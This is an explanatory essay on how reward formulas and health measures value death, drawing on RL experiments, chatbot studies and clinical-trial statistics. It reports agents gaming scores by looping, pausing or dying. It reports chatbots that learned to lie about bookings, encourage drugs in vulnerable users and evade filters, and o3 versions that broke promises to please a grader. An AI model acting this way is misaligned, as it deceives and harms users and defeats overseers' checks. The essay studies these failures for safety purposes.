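Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act and giving it a number, the reward, after each step. Training usually runs in episodes, which end when the agent finishes its task or fails at it, for example when a simulated robot falls over. The agent then gets no more rewards, which is equivalent to getting a reward of 0 forever. Martin, Everitt and Hutter's theorems therefore suggest that agents with negative rewards will end episodes early and agents with positive rewards will prolong them.

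*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes how the choice of reward formula can encourage an agent to prolong or end an episode in practical training. The paper studies adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task by copying an expert. A second neural network, the discriminator, scores each step with a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the step resembles the expert's. Researchers commonly turned D into a reward using either −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. Both rise with D, so they rank individual steps in the same order. But the positive formula rewards the agent for prolonging an episode, while the negative one penalises it for every extra step.

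When rewards are positive, an agent can earn more by delaying the end of an episode. In a small example, an expert walks from a starting point to a halfway point and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues calculate that these two steps earn about 0.3 and 0.48. If rewards are discounted by 1 per cent per step, an agent that copies the expert earns about 0.77 in total. An agent that reaches the halfway point, walks back to the start and then sets out again earns about 1.06, because it collects the first reward twice, even though the step back earns nothing.

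The same fault affected a more realistic task, in which a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations, but the agent trained with the always-positive reward completely failed to learn from them. On another task, controlling a one-legged hopping robot, agents trained with that reward did suspiciously well. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that the agent got the same reward for every step whatever it did. It could learn only to keep the episode going, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score.

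Negative rewards have the opposite effect. The agent does better by ending the episode, so they lead to collapse in tasks where it should keep going. A reward formula that allows both signs can fail in the same way. Early in training the discriminator easily recognises the clumsy agent, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues say that agents commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

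This could affect the retired teacher's score, even though it favours life once the agent is competent. Subtracting her frustrated preferences from her satisfied ones gave 7 − 3 = 4 if she was alive and 0 if she was dead. An agent that had only just begun training might satisfy three of her ten preferences, which gives 3 − 7 = −4. Death would then score higher because the agent hadn't yet learned to help.

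### Learning a value for the end

Kostrikov and colleagues addressed the problem by no longer assuming that the end of an episode is worth 0. They added a marker to each state showing whether the episode was over, and used the discriminator to score the end state as it scored every other state. The end state gets a high reward if the expert's behaviour shows that ending is desirable, and a low one otherwise.

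Suppose a clumsy agent earns −2 at every step and the discount is again 1 per cent. Carrying on for ever is worth −200 and ending at once is worth 0, so the agent ends the episode. If it learns that the end state earns −3 per step, ending is worth about −297, and the agent carries on.

With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the people, although their demonstrations were noisy. Agents trained with the formula that allows both signs also needed the change to stop ending episodes early.

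A designer could use the same method to learn the death value from examples of good care instead of choosing it. But Kostrikov and colleagues set everything in the end state to zero except the marker, so all endings look alike. Whether the teacher died in bed at ninety-five or the agent killed her tonight, the end state and its value would be the same. The agent could learn to tell these deaths apart only from the steps that led up to them.

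These agents also ended their own episodes, which harmed nobody. An agent with a negative score can stop its losses by switching itself off, so the experiments don't show that it would kill someone else to stop them. The experiments would apply more directly to a care robot trained in a simulation that ended whenever the patient died, because the patient's death would then end the robot's losses too. A designer could easily make this mistake, since without a patient there is nothing left to simulate.

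Kostrikov and colleagues note that a 1999 paper on reward design had described the looping behaviour. The agents in *Satisfied, Not Solving* were still stopping early in 2026.

### Stopping to avoid a loss in games

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays old Nintendo games. It records a person playing, identifies values in the console's memory that tend to rise, and then searches for button presses that raise them further. The program is best known for its play in Tetris, where it stacked the pieces badly and paused the game permanently just before it would have ended. The pause, which prevented a loss without winning the game, resembles permanent sedation more than killing.

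People often cite *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) for an agent that played Road Runner, a game in which a bird flees from a coyote. The agent killed itself at the end of level one to avoid losing in level two. Dying kept it on level one, where points were easier to earn. As in Tetris, the programmers' score normally rises with good play, but at one point the agent did better by not continuing.

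The main experiment in the same work tested two ways of preventing such outcomes. Saunders and colleagues counted any death on level one as a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play and blocked its dangerous moves. They then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions and let it take over the blocking. Deaths fell to one in every 10,000 frames, from about one in every 200 with no oversight.

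They compared this with a penalty. The agent could still make the fatal move, but doing so lost it more points than it could earn in the rest of the game. Dying was therefore never worthwhile, yet the agent never entirely stopped making the move. In Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, they traced the problem to forgetting. Once the agent had mostly stopped making the mistake, it no longer met the penalty, so it forgot how bad the mistake was and had to make it again to relearn.

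This is a problem for any designer who hopes to protect the teacher by attaching a very large penalty to her death. A large enough penalty always keeps her alive in the calculations, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to experience the penalty first, and perhaps again every so often. That is tolerable in Pong but impossible when the penalty is for the death of the only teacher.

Blocking worked better, but it did not fully work in every game. The Pong classifier stopped every catastrophe, even when Saunders and colleagues deliberately trained an agent to seek them. In Road Runner the dangers were more varied, and the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. A rule against killing a person would have to cover far more situations than a rule about touching the coyote in Road Runner.

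### Changing the user

An agent that depends on people's approval can also raise its score by changing the people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on chatbots trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, and used other language models to play the users. In each round the chatbot held thousands of conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made well-rated answers more likely. The experiments used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

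| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Lie that the booking worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Doubt about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
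| Politics | A question that gives away the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew stronger, although the original model had behaved well almost everywhere. Larger models from the Gemma 2 family learned similar behaviour.

The booking case comes closest to the thought experiment. The user wants a ticket, the chatbot can't provide one, and admitting the error tends to earn a bad rating. If the chatbot lies, the user wrongly believes the ticket is booked, and the preference remains unmet. But if it asks whether New York is such a good idea in this weather, and the user drops the trip, the chatbot has removed the preference it couldn't satisfy.

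In the advice setting, the chatbot changed what people did. Users who tried the harmful behaviour enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, much as exposing Bob to conspiracy theories led to higher reward in Carroll and colleagues' model of changing preferences. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic. The therapy and politics settings are weaker evidence that the chatbot changed anyone, since it mostly told people what they already wanted to hear.

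### Two users in a hundred

Most people probably wouldn't thank a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Most gave good ratings only to sound advice, but a few were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and would reward bad advice. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful urges and behaved properly with everyone else. Other differences in their backgrounds worked just as well as telling the chatbot that these users were gullible.

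Such a model is hard to detect. If it gives dangerous advice to every vulnerable user and to nobody else, the other 98 per cent of its conversations are fine. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. An agent that looked after a large population could likewise appear safe in nearly all its dealings with people, and a designer who checked only its average behaviour would miss the few people it harmed.

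Only living users can give thumbs-up ratings. If someone died after following the chatbot's advice, the designer would keep that person's earlier ratings, including the thumbs-up for the advice, but receive no more. The dead would be left out of later ratings without anyone having decided to exclude them. None of the simulated users died, so Williams and colleagues' results can't show whether a model would learn to exploit this.

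### Attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's results on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a plain instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, or a five-point scale, and they tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to nudge users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. This fits Soares's warning about patched goals, since the filter led the chatbot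 to remove users' desire to book instead of giving them false beliefs.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations. The chatbot still learned to cause harm, apparently from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Sometimes it included plans to deceive people for their own good. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and caution that a model's written reasoning may not show how it really reached its answer. An overseer who reads that reasoning to detect a dangerous agent might find only well-meaning justifications.

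The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In Carroll and colleagues' model, influence can become more worthwhile when a system plans further ahead. Williams and colleagues couldn't test this because training became too unstable when they tried up to ten exchanges. They didn't use real people, partly because it would have been unethical in these settings. They point to another study from the same year in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions, where less was at stake.

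### Why a high score may never be learned

The agent in the thought experiment considers everything it could do and picks whatever scores highest. Training doesn't necessarily produce such an agent, because it can't reinforce behaviour that the model never tries, however well that behaviour would have scored.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this under a training method called GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score above average. In each batch, a behaviour strengthens in proportion to π × Ā, where π is the fraction of attempts that include it and Ā is its average advantage over the others. Suppose a common behaviour appears in half of the attempts and has an advantage of 0.1, while a rare one appears in one attempt in a thousand and has an advantage of 2. The products are 0.05 and 0.002, so the common behaviour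 grows twenty-five times as fast at first, despite its much smaller advantage. In the report's results, a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage together predicted its change more accurately than frequency alone.

An assistant in training presumably never kills anyone, so π for killing is 0. Its training therefore wouldn't teach it either to kill the teacher or not to kill her, even under a score that peaks at her death. What it does when it first gets the chance depends on what it has learned from everything else. An assistant that has learned habits of helping people will probably go on helping, but one that has learned to look for whatever scores highest might work out that killing her does.

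### Testing whether a model follows its grader

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a model's goal is to help or to get a high score, because both goals lead to the same actions whenever helping scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

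The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The choice makes no difference to how a program runs. If each copy then used the marks it believed the grader preferred, its behaviour depended on the grader's preferences rather than those of OpenAI's leaders. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a model that read them in its instructions might recognise that it was being tested, and some models did.

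To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified the right party. But when users and the grader disagreed, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues think they hadn't trained this model thoroughly enough to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. Even so, teaching a model to care about users' approval seems to have been harder than teaching it to care about a grader's.

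They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across fourteen coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented European law. Behaviour changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was strong in some tests and weak or uncertain in others.

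Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but its task then turned out to be impossible without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

One early copy had about twice the odds of breaking its promise as the other, and one late copy had about 68 times the odds of the other. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. However, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it had seen any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour, while believing the opposite made it mostly honest.

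Other signs suggest the same thing, though Højmark and colleagues chose the most striking transcripts. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but a note in the file showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader.

The finding may not hold for every model. During a training course, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. One person's replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 results, but it suggests that reinforcement learning alone isn't always enough to make a model seek reward.

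### What makes reward-seeking more likely

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A model trained only to book flights can learn what a good booking looks like, but if it trains on a thousand unrelated tasks, learning what the grader rewards will help with all of them.

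*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. Even when reward-seeking is very unlikely at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominate by the end. The variety needed follows roughly a power law, growing by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold drop in the starting probability. This result comes from simple equations and is not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

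Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that could do well in training, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Some training techniques may help a model with the intended motives score about as well as one that chases reward, which would remove much of the pressure towards reward-seeking.

None of these models had an explicit preference score to maximise. Their graders mostly checked code and completed tasks, and the models had to guess what the graders would reward. Whether a reward-seeking assistant would let the teacher die, or kill her, would therefore depend on what it believed about its grader. If it believed the grader marked down any harm to her, it would probably keep her safe, just as the late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it thought honesty would be rewarded. If it believed the grader counted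 only unmet wants and ignored those of the dead, it would have a reason to kill her. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is watching, a reward-seeker has no approval to pursue, so its good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of what it would do alone with her.

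## Health statistics: how measures in use count patients who die

Medical researchers have had to choose death values for decades, because patients die during trials and a dead patient can't fill in a questionnaire. Deaths also distort measures that count bad events, because a dead patient can't go back into hospital or catch another infection, just as the health assistant's patient could no longer get sick. The researchers' options resemble Hibbard's four options for the dead, but they have tried theirs on real patients.

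### When the sickest patients leave the average

Suppose a trial measures quality of life on a scale from 0 to 100. On usual care, five patients would score 90, 80, 70, 30 and 20, an average of 58. A new treatment adds 5 points for each of the first three and kills the other two. The survivors average 85, so the treatment appears highly effective, mainly because the average no longer includes the two sickest patients.

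Statisticians call this problem truncation by death. It differs from ordinary missing data, where a patient who forgets to return a questionnaire still has a quality of life, even though nobody recorded it. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* treats the outcome as undefined for a patient who has died. Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, describe four strategies from an international guideline on clinical trials. Researchers can imagine that nobody had died, build death into the outcome, use only what they measured before death, or compare only the patients who would survive under either treatment. The table applies a version of each strategy to the five patients and also gives the simple average of survivors.

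| How the trial handles the two deaths | Usual care | New treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 58 | 85 | +27 |
| Keep their last scores of 30 and 20 | 58 | 61 | +3 |
| Imagine that they had lived and also gained 5 points | 58 | 63 | +5 |
| Score them 0 | 58 | 51 | −7 |
| Compare only patients who would survive either way | 80 | 85 | +5 |

Only scoring the deaths as 0 counts against a treatment that kills two patients in five.

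### What each rule rewards

Studies still commonly leave out patients who die. *Effects of mechanical insufflation-exsufflation on ventilator-free days in intensive care unit subjects*, a trial of a machine that helps patients clear their lungs, compared time on a ventilator and time in intensive care among survivors only. *Causal Inference for All* (2026) warns that such comparisons are generally biased because different kinds of patient survive in each group. The bias can make a good treatment look worse. If a drug keeps frail patients alive, their low scores reduce its average, and a drug that let them die would look better. As in Carol's case, when the dead are left out, the average rises if anyone below it dies.

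Keeping a patient's last score made Carol's death neutral, but it favours an early death when an illness gets steadily worse. A patient who dies in March keeps her March score, while one who lives until June has a lower score by then. Another version averages a patient's scores over the time she was alive, which *Robust evaluation of treatment effects in longitudinal studies with truncation by death* (2025) describes as dividing the cumulative outcome by the time before death. This is the same calculation as the teacher's mean over the years she lived, so it can also peak early.

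Researchers can reduce the danger by reporting survival alongside quality of life. For people with advanced cancer, *Handling missing values in patient-reported outcome data* reports the average quality of life among those still alive at each treatment cycle and the probability of surviving that long. A doctor can discuss both figures with the patient. An agent that maximises a score needs one number, so its designer would have to decide how many points of quality of life a percentage point of survival is worth.

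Scoring death as 0 is standard in intensive care, where many trials count ventilator-free days. These are the days, usually out of the first 28, on which a patient is alive and breathing without a machine. Patients who die score 0, and so do patients who need the ventilator for all 28 days, even if they come off it on day 30 and go home. Someone maximising the count would therefore have no reason to keep such a patient alive.

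Counting deaths as zeros can also hide differences among survivors. *Use of oXiris® vs standard AN69ST filters in sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* compared two blood filters in very ill patients, about 70 per cent of whom died within 28 days in each group. The median number of ventilator-free days was 0 for both filters, and it would have stayed at 0 if every survivor had recovered a week sooner. The result of the worst-off rule stayed fixed in much the same way after Carol's death.

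Pham and colleagues note that a trial could score death as a negative number instead of 0 on a quality-of-life scale, but that choosing the number would require clinical judgement and advice from patients. Some statisticians avoid the choice by ranking outcomes. *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) explains that researchers commonly rank death below every other outcome, which is itself an assumption, and can then estimate the probability that a patient does better with the treatment than without it. But a ranking ignores how much better or worse one outcome is than another. In the example, the new treatment comes out ahead by this measure because three patients out of five do better with it, even though those three gain 5 points each and the other two die.

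*Causal Inference for All* recounts a 1995 proposal to use the chance that a patient is alive with a quality of life above a set threshold. If the threshold is 50, the same three of the five patients meet this standard under usual care and under the new treatment. The deaths of the other two don't affect the result, because their quality of life would not have been above 50 if they had lived.

Comparing only patients who would survive on either treatment shows only how a treatment affects the quality of life of people it doesn't kill. The comparison leaves out everyone the treatment does kill, so it is safe only alongside a count of deaths. Researchers also can't tell which patients belong in the comparison, because nobody knows whether a patient who survived on one treatment would have survived on the other. Pham and colleagues point out that if neither treatment affects who dies, all the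 survivors belong in the comparison, so the simple survivors' average is valid.

That was plausible in the trial Pham and colleagues reanalysed, which compared one dose of radiotherapy with several doses over five days in 686 people whose cancer was pressing on the spinal canal. By the eighth week, 38 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other had died. Patients who had the single dose scored about 2.8 to 4.0 points lower out of 100, depending on the method used to handle deaths, and no method gave clear evidence of a difference. The choice of method mattered little because the two groups died at similar rates. It matters most when a treatment changes who dies, and an agent looking for the highest score might change who dies on purpose.

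Methodologists haven't agreed on the best way to count patients who die. Bahti, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes*, asked a panel of 31 people what makes a good method. Most were trial specialists, and eight had been critically ill or had cared for someone who was. The panel agreed that a method should be accurate, easy to interpret, clinically relevant and relevant to patients. Nobody has measured how well the existing methods meet these criteria. None of the four criteria covers what would happen if somebody tried to maximise the result, probably because researchers use these methods to compare treatments, not to reward anyone.

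### A penalty for readmissions

In the United States, some hospital payments depend on a measure that deaths can improve. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in 2010. It reduces a hospital's payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, when too many patients return within 30 days of going home. The programme first covered heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia, and the penalties started in October 2012. At first a hospital could lose up to 1 per cent of its payments, according to *Reducing Heart Failure Hospital Readmissions*, and the limit later rose to 3 per cent. *Association of Insurance Type With Inpatient Surgical 30-Day Readmissions* reports that the programme penalised three quarters of hospitals in the 2019 financial year.

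A patient who dies at home can't be readmitted. Suppose a hospital discharges 100 patients, of whom 20 would normally return within 30 days. If five of the 20 die before returning, the readmission rate falls from 20 to 15 per cent and the hospital seems to have improved.

Researchers disagree about whether the programme's financial incentive led to more deaths as an unintended side effect. One worry is that doctors under pressure to avoid readmissions might turn away people who needed a hospital bed. Another is that the penalties might worsen care at hospitals that were already short of money.

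Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. They divided the decade into four periods: two before the programme's announcement, one between the announcement and the start of penalties, and one after the penalties began. They measured how the share of patients who died within 30 days of discharge changed from each period to the next. The table gives those changes in percentage points.

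| Condition | Before the programme | After the announcement | After the penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | No significant change |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |

Mortality after heart failure was already rising, but it rose faster once the programme existed. Mortality after pneumonia had been nearly flat and began to rise. Mortality after heart attacks improved when the programme was announced. The rise in deaths was mainly among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were keeping out people who needed care. In a passage quoted by The Hospitalist, Wadhera and colleagues call the possibility that the programme caused the deaths "most concerning".

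However, when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of within 30 days of discharge, the programme's penalties weren't associated with a significant increase in deaths for any of the three conditions. The count from admission includes people who die in hospital. If hospitals began sending dying patients home sooner, for example, deaths after discharge would rise even if no more people died.

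Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, reached the opposite conclusion from much the same records, covering about nine million stays between 2006 and 2014. They calculated monthly death rates, adjusted for how ill patients were, and checked whether the trend changed when the programme was announced or when the penalties began. Readmissions clearly fell from 2010, but the trend in deaths after discharge did not change significantly at either date. For heart failure, the rise in these deaths seemed to start in 2007, three years before the programme.

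Their figures also suggest that some deaths moved from hospital to home. Between 2006 and 2014, deaths in hospital from pneumonia fell from 5.3 to 4.0 per cent, while deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.6 to 8.6 per cent. The combined figure stayed at about 13.2 per cent. But for heart failure it rose from 12.7 to 13.6 per cent, so a shift in where people died can't explain all of the change. These figures aren't adjusted for changes in how ill the patients were.

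The studies' findings on heart failure are closer than their conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues found that deaths after discharge were rising by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement and by 0.010 afterwards. That difference would add up to 0.18 points over the thirty months between the announcement and the penalties. Wadhera and colleagues found a similar extra rise of 0.22 points, though the two calculations aren't strictly comparable. Khera and colleagues couldn't rule out chance, so their result is weak evidence that the programme did no harm. The studies do conflict on pneumonia, because Khera and colleagues found that deaths stopped rising after the announcement.

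Later work hasn't resolved the disagreement. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compared deaths in the penalty period with a projection from earlier trends. After heart failure, mortality was 0.67 points above the projection among white patients but not clearly different from it among black patients, whose readmissions had fallen more. After pneumonia, mortality did not differ clearly from the projection in either group. *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, a review, lists another study that found higher mortality from heart failure in the penalty phase. A small increase in deaths from heart failure seems quite possible, but the evidence that the programme caused it is weak.

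Counting deaths together with readmissions would remove the reward for deaths, whichever side is right. Glance, Li and Dick (2017), in *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint*, compared hospital rankings based on readmissions alone with rankings based on death or readmission, partly because many clinicians think the existing measure is unfair to hospitals that keep more patients alive. In the example of the 100 patients, the combined rate stays at 20 per cent when five of them die at home, because those five would otherwise have counted as readmissions. The hospital therefore neither gains nor loses from their deaths.

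Counting the days that patients spend alive and out of hospital would be a better measure. A patient who returns to hospital for four days out of thirty scores 26, and one who dies on the third day scores about 3. *Cross-sectoral follow-up after hospital discharge from a geriatric ward*, a trial protocol published in 2025, includes days out of hospital partly because deaths distort them less than they distort readmissions. Each day after a patient's death must count as 0, because dividing by the days each patient lived would again ignore the days lost to death.

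### Lives that lower the total

Health economists add up years of life, adjusted for quality. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year in perfect health, or a longer period in worse health that has the same value. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), perfect health has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0. NICE, which recommends which treatments the health service in England should fund, compares a treatment's extra cost with the extra QALYs it provides.

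The values come from surveys of the public. A standard questionnaire, the EQ-5D, describes a person's mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression, and members of the public say how many years of life they would give up to avoid various combinations of problems. They judge some combinations to be worse than being dead. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) explains how a survey turns this judgement into a number. Suppose someone is indifferent between five healthy years and ten healthy years followed by ten years in a very bad state. Both options are then worth 5. Since the ten healthy years are worth 10, the ten bad years must be worth −5, or −0.5 per year.

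Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020), in *Drop Dead*, trace the scale to a 1970 index that defined death as a complete loss of function, so nothing could be worse. Two years later, another group kept death at 0 but suggested there might be fates worse than death, with negative values. Sampson and colleagues call the decision to fix the scale at death arbitrary.

The number of people who score below zero depends on the survey. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied three sets of values to large samples of English adults.

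| Set of values | Worst possible state | English adults below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, from the 1990s | −0.594 | 1.5% |
| England, 2018 | −0.285 | 0.7% |
| UK, 2026 | −0.567 | 1.2% |

NICE adopted the 2026 set in August 2026. It is based on 1,200 interviews, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026). The true share of people with scores below zero is probably higher, because Cheng and colleagues' samples excluded people in care homes.

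Schneider imagines Alice, whose state of health has a value of −0.1. A new treatment would give her ten more years in that state at no extra cost. Ten years at −0.1 comes to −1 QALY, so the recommendation would be to withhold the treatment, even if Alice enjoys her life and badly wants to be treated. A similar effect appeared in NICE's 2019 appraisal of nusinersen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. In one scenario, four of the seven living states had negative values, so longer survival in those states reduced the estimated benefit.

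An agent that simply maximised total QALYs would prefer to cure Alice, because ten years in perfect health are worth 10 QALYs. If it couldn't cure her, or could do more good elsewhere with the money, killing her would still gain 1 QALY and cost almost nothing. It would treat everyone else whose health is valued below zero in the same way. NICE, by contrast, advises on funding, and patients can accept or refuse treatment. Schneider expects health services to keep providing ventilators to severely ill people whatever the sums imply. He is more concerned that negative values could lower a group's average without anyone noticing.

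The negative values also come from healthy people imagining an illness, not from the people they describe. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, surveyed 6,611 Swedes aged 65 or over and found 115 whose health had a value below zero in the older UK set. About 45 per cent of the 115 said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15 per cent were very dissatisfied with their lives. A Swedish set of values, based on what people said about their own health, never falls below 0.34. An agent using the UK values would therefore be satisfying the preferences of healthy people, and might kill someone who was content.

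Schneider proposes that extending a life should never count as a loss. Setting every negative value to 0 would achieve this and remove the agent's gain from killing Alice, but the agent would then also gain nothing by raising someone from −0.5 to −0.1. It would give the people in the worst health the lowest priority unless it could raise them above 0.

Sampson and colleagues would stop asking the public about death and fix the scale at some other state, such as the worst one the questionnaire can describe. If that state is 0 and perfect health is still 1, Alice's value on the 2026 scale rises from −0.1 to about 0.3, and ten more years are worth 3 QALYs. They argue that economic evaluation doesn't need to know how death compares with states of health. That seems right for treatments that only improve health, but the change affects treatments that lengthen life. On the present scale, an extra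 year at 0.5 is worth as much as raising a year from 0.5 to 1. On the new scale, the extra year is worth 0.68 and the improvement only 0.32. The new scale still gives death a value relative to illness, but nobody has asked the public whether they agree with that value.

The meaning of zero matters outside economics too. Barrie (2014) warns that people can take a negative score to mean that a patient would be "better off dead", which could influence debates about euthanasia.

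### Computers that learn to treat patients

Some medical software learns by maximising a score. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician, which used hospital records to learn how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the end of each case it gained 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. If the chance of survival is p, the expected score is 200p − 100, ignoring the small discount for later rewards. The expected score is therefore highest when survival is most likely, as it would be with any other pair of numbers that gave survival the higher value. The score does not depend on how healthy the survivors are.

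A single reward at the end gives a system little to learn from, so other sepsis systems add smaller ones during treatment, for example when a patient's organs start to recover. If the penalty for death is too small, a slow recovery can then score worse than an early death. Suppose survival is worth 15 points, death −15, and each four-hour period of organ failure −1. A patient who recovers after 20 periods scores −5, but one who recovers after 31 periods, or just over five days, scores −16, which is worse than the −15 for dying at once.

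*Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients*, a study of people with pneumonia, uses hospital-free days as its outcome. Patients score the number of days out of 28 that they spend alive and at home, and those who die in hospital or stay for 28 days or more score 0. If 90 patients went home after ten days and ten went home after thirty, the total would be 90 × 18 = 1,620 free days. A drug that sent the 90 home a day earlier and killed the other ten, who score 0 either way, would raise the total to 1,710. The researchers would notice the deaths because they also recorded them as a separate outcome, but a computer given only the total of free days could not detect them.

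### Writing a death value

Pham and colleagues want researchers to decide how to count deaths when they define the question, before they analyse any data. A designer could make the same decision before training an agent, and could test each rule by working out whose death would raise the score. The tests should include people who would add little or nothing to the score if they lived, such as a patient who needs a ventilator for a month.

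Sampson and colleagues also distinguish being dead, which is a state, from death, which is an event. Giving the state a value of 0 doesn't require giving the event a value of 0. A designer could keep the dead at 0, so that the score doesn't keep falling after every natural death, and subtract a large amount whenever the agent causes a death. The agent would then need a way to distinguish the deaths it caused from the others, which none of the medical measures provides.

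Hospitals are a poor guide to how strongly a very capable agent would respond to a bad death value. Their staff want patients to live, the law forbids them to kill, and Medicare publishes death rates as well as readmission rates. With these restraints in place, the readmission penalties may have raised mortality by a few tenths of a percentage point, or not at all. An agent with no aim except its score would lack those restraints and could search for ways to raise the score that no hospital would consider. The AI Clinician couldn't search this way because it only chose among 25 combinations of doses for patients whom doctors had already treated.
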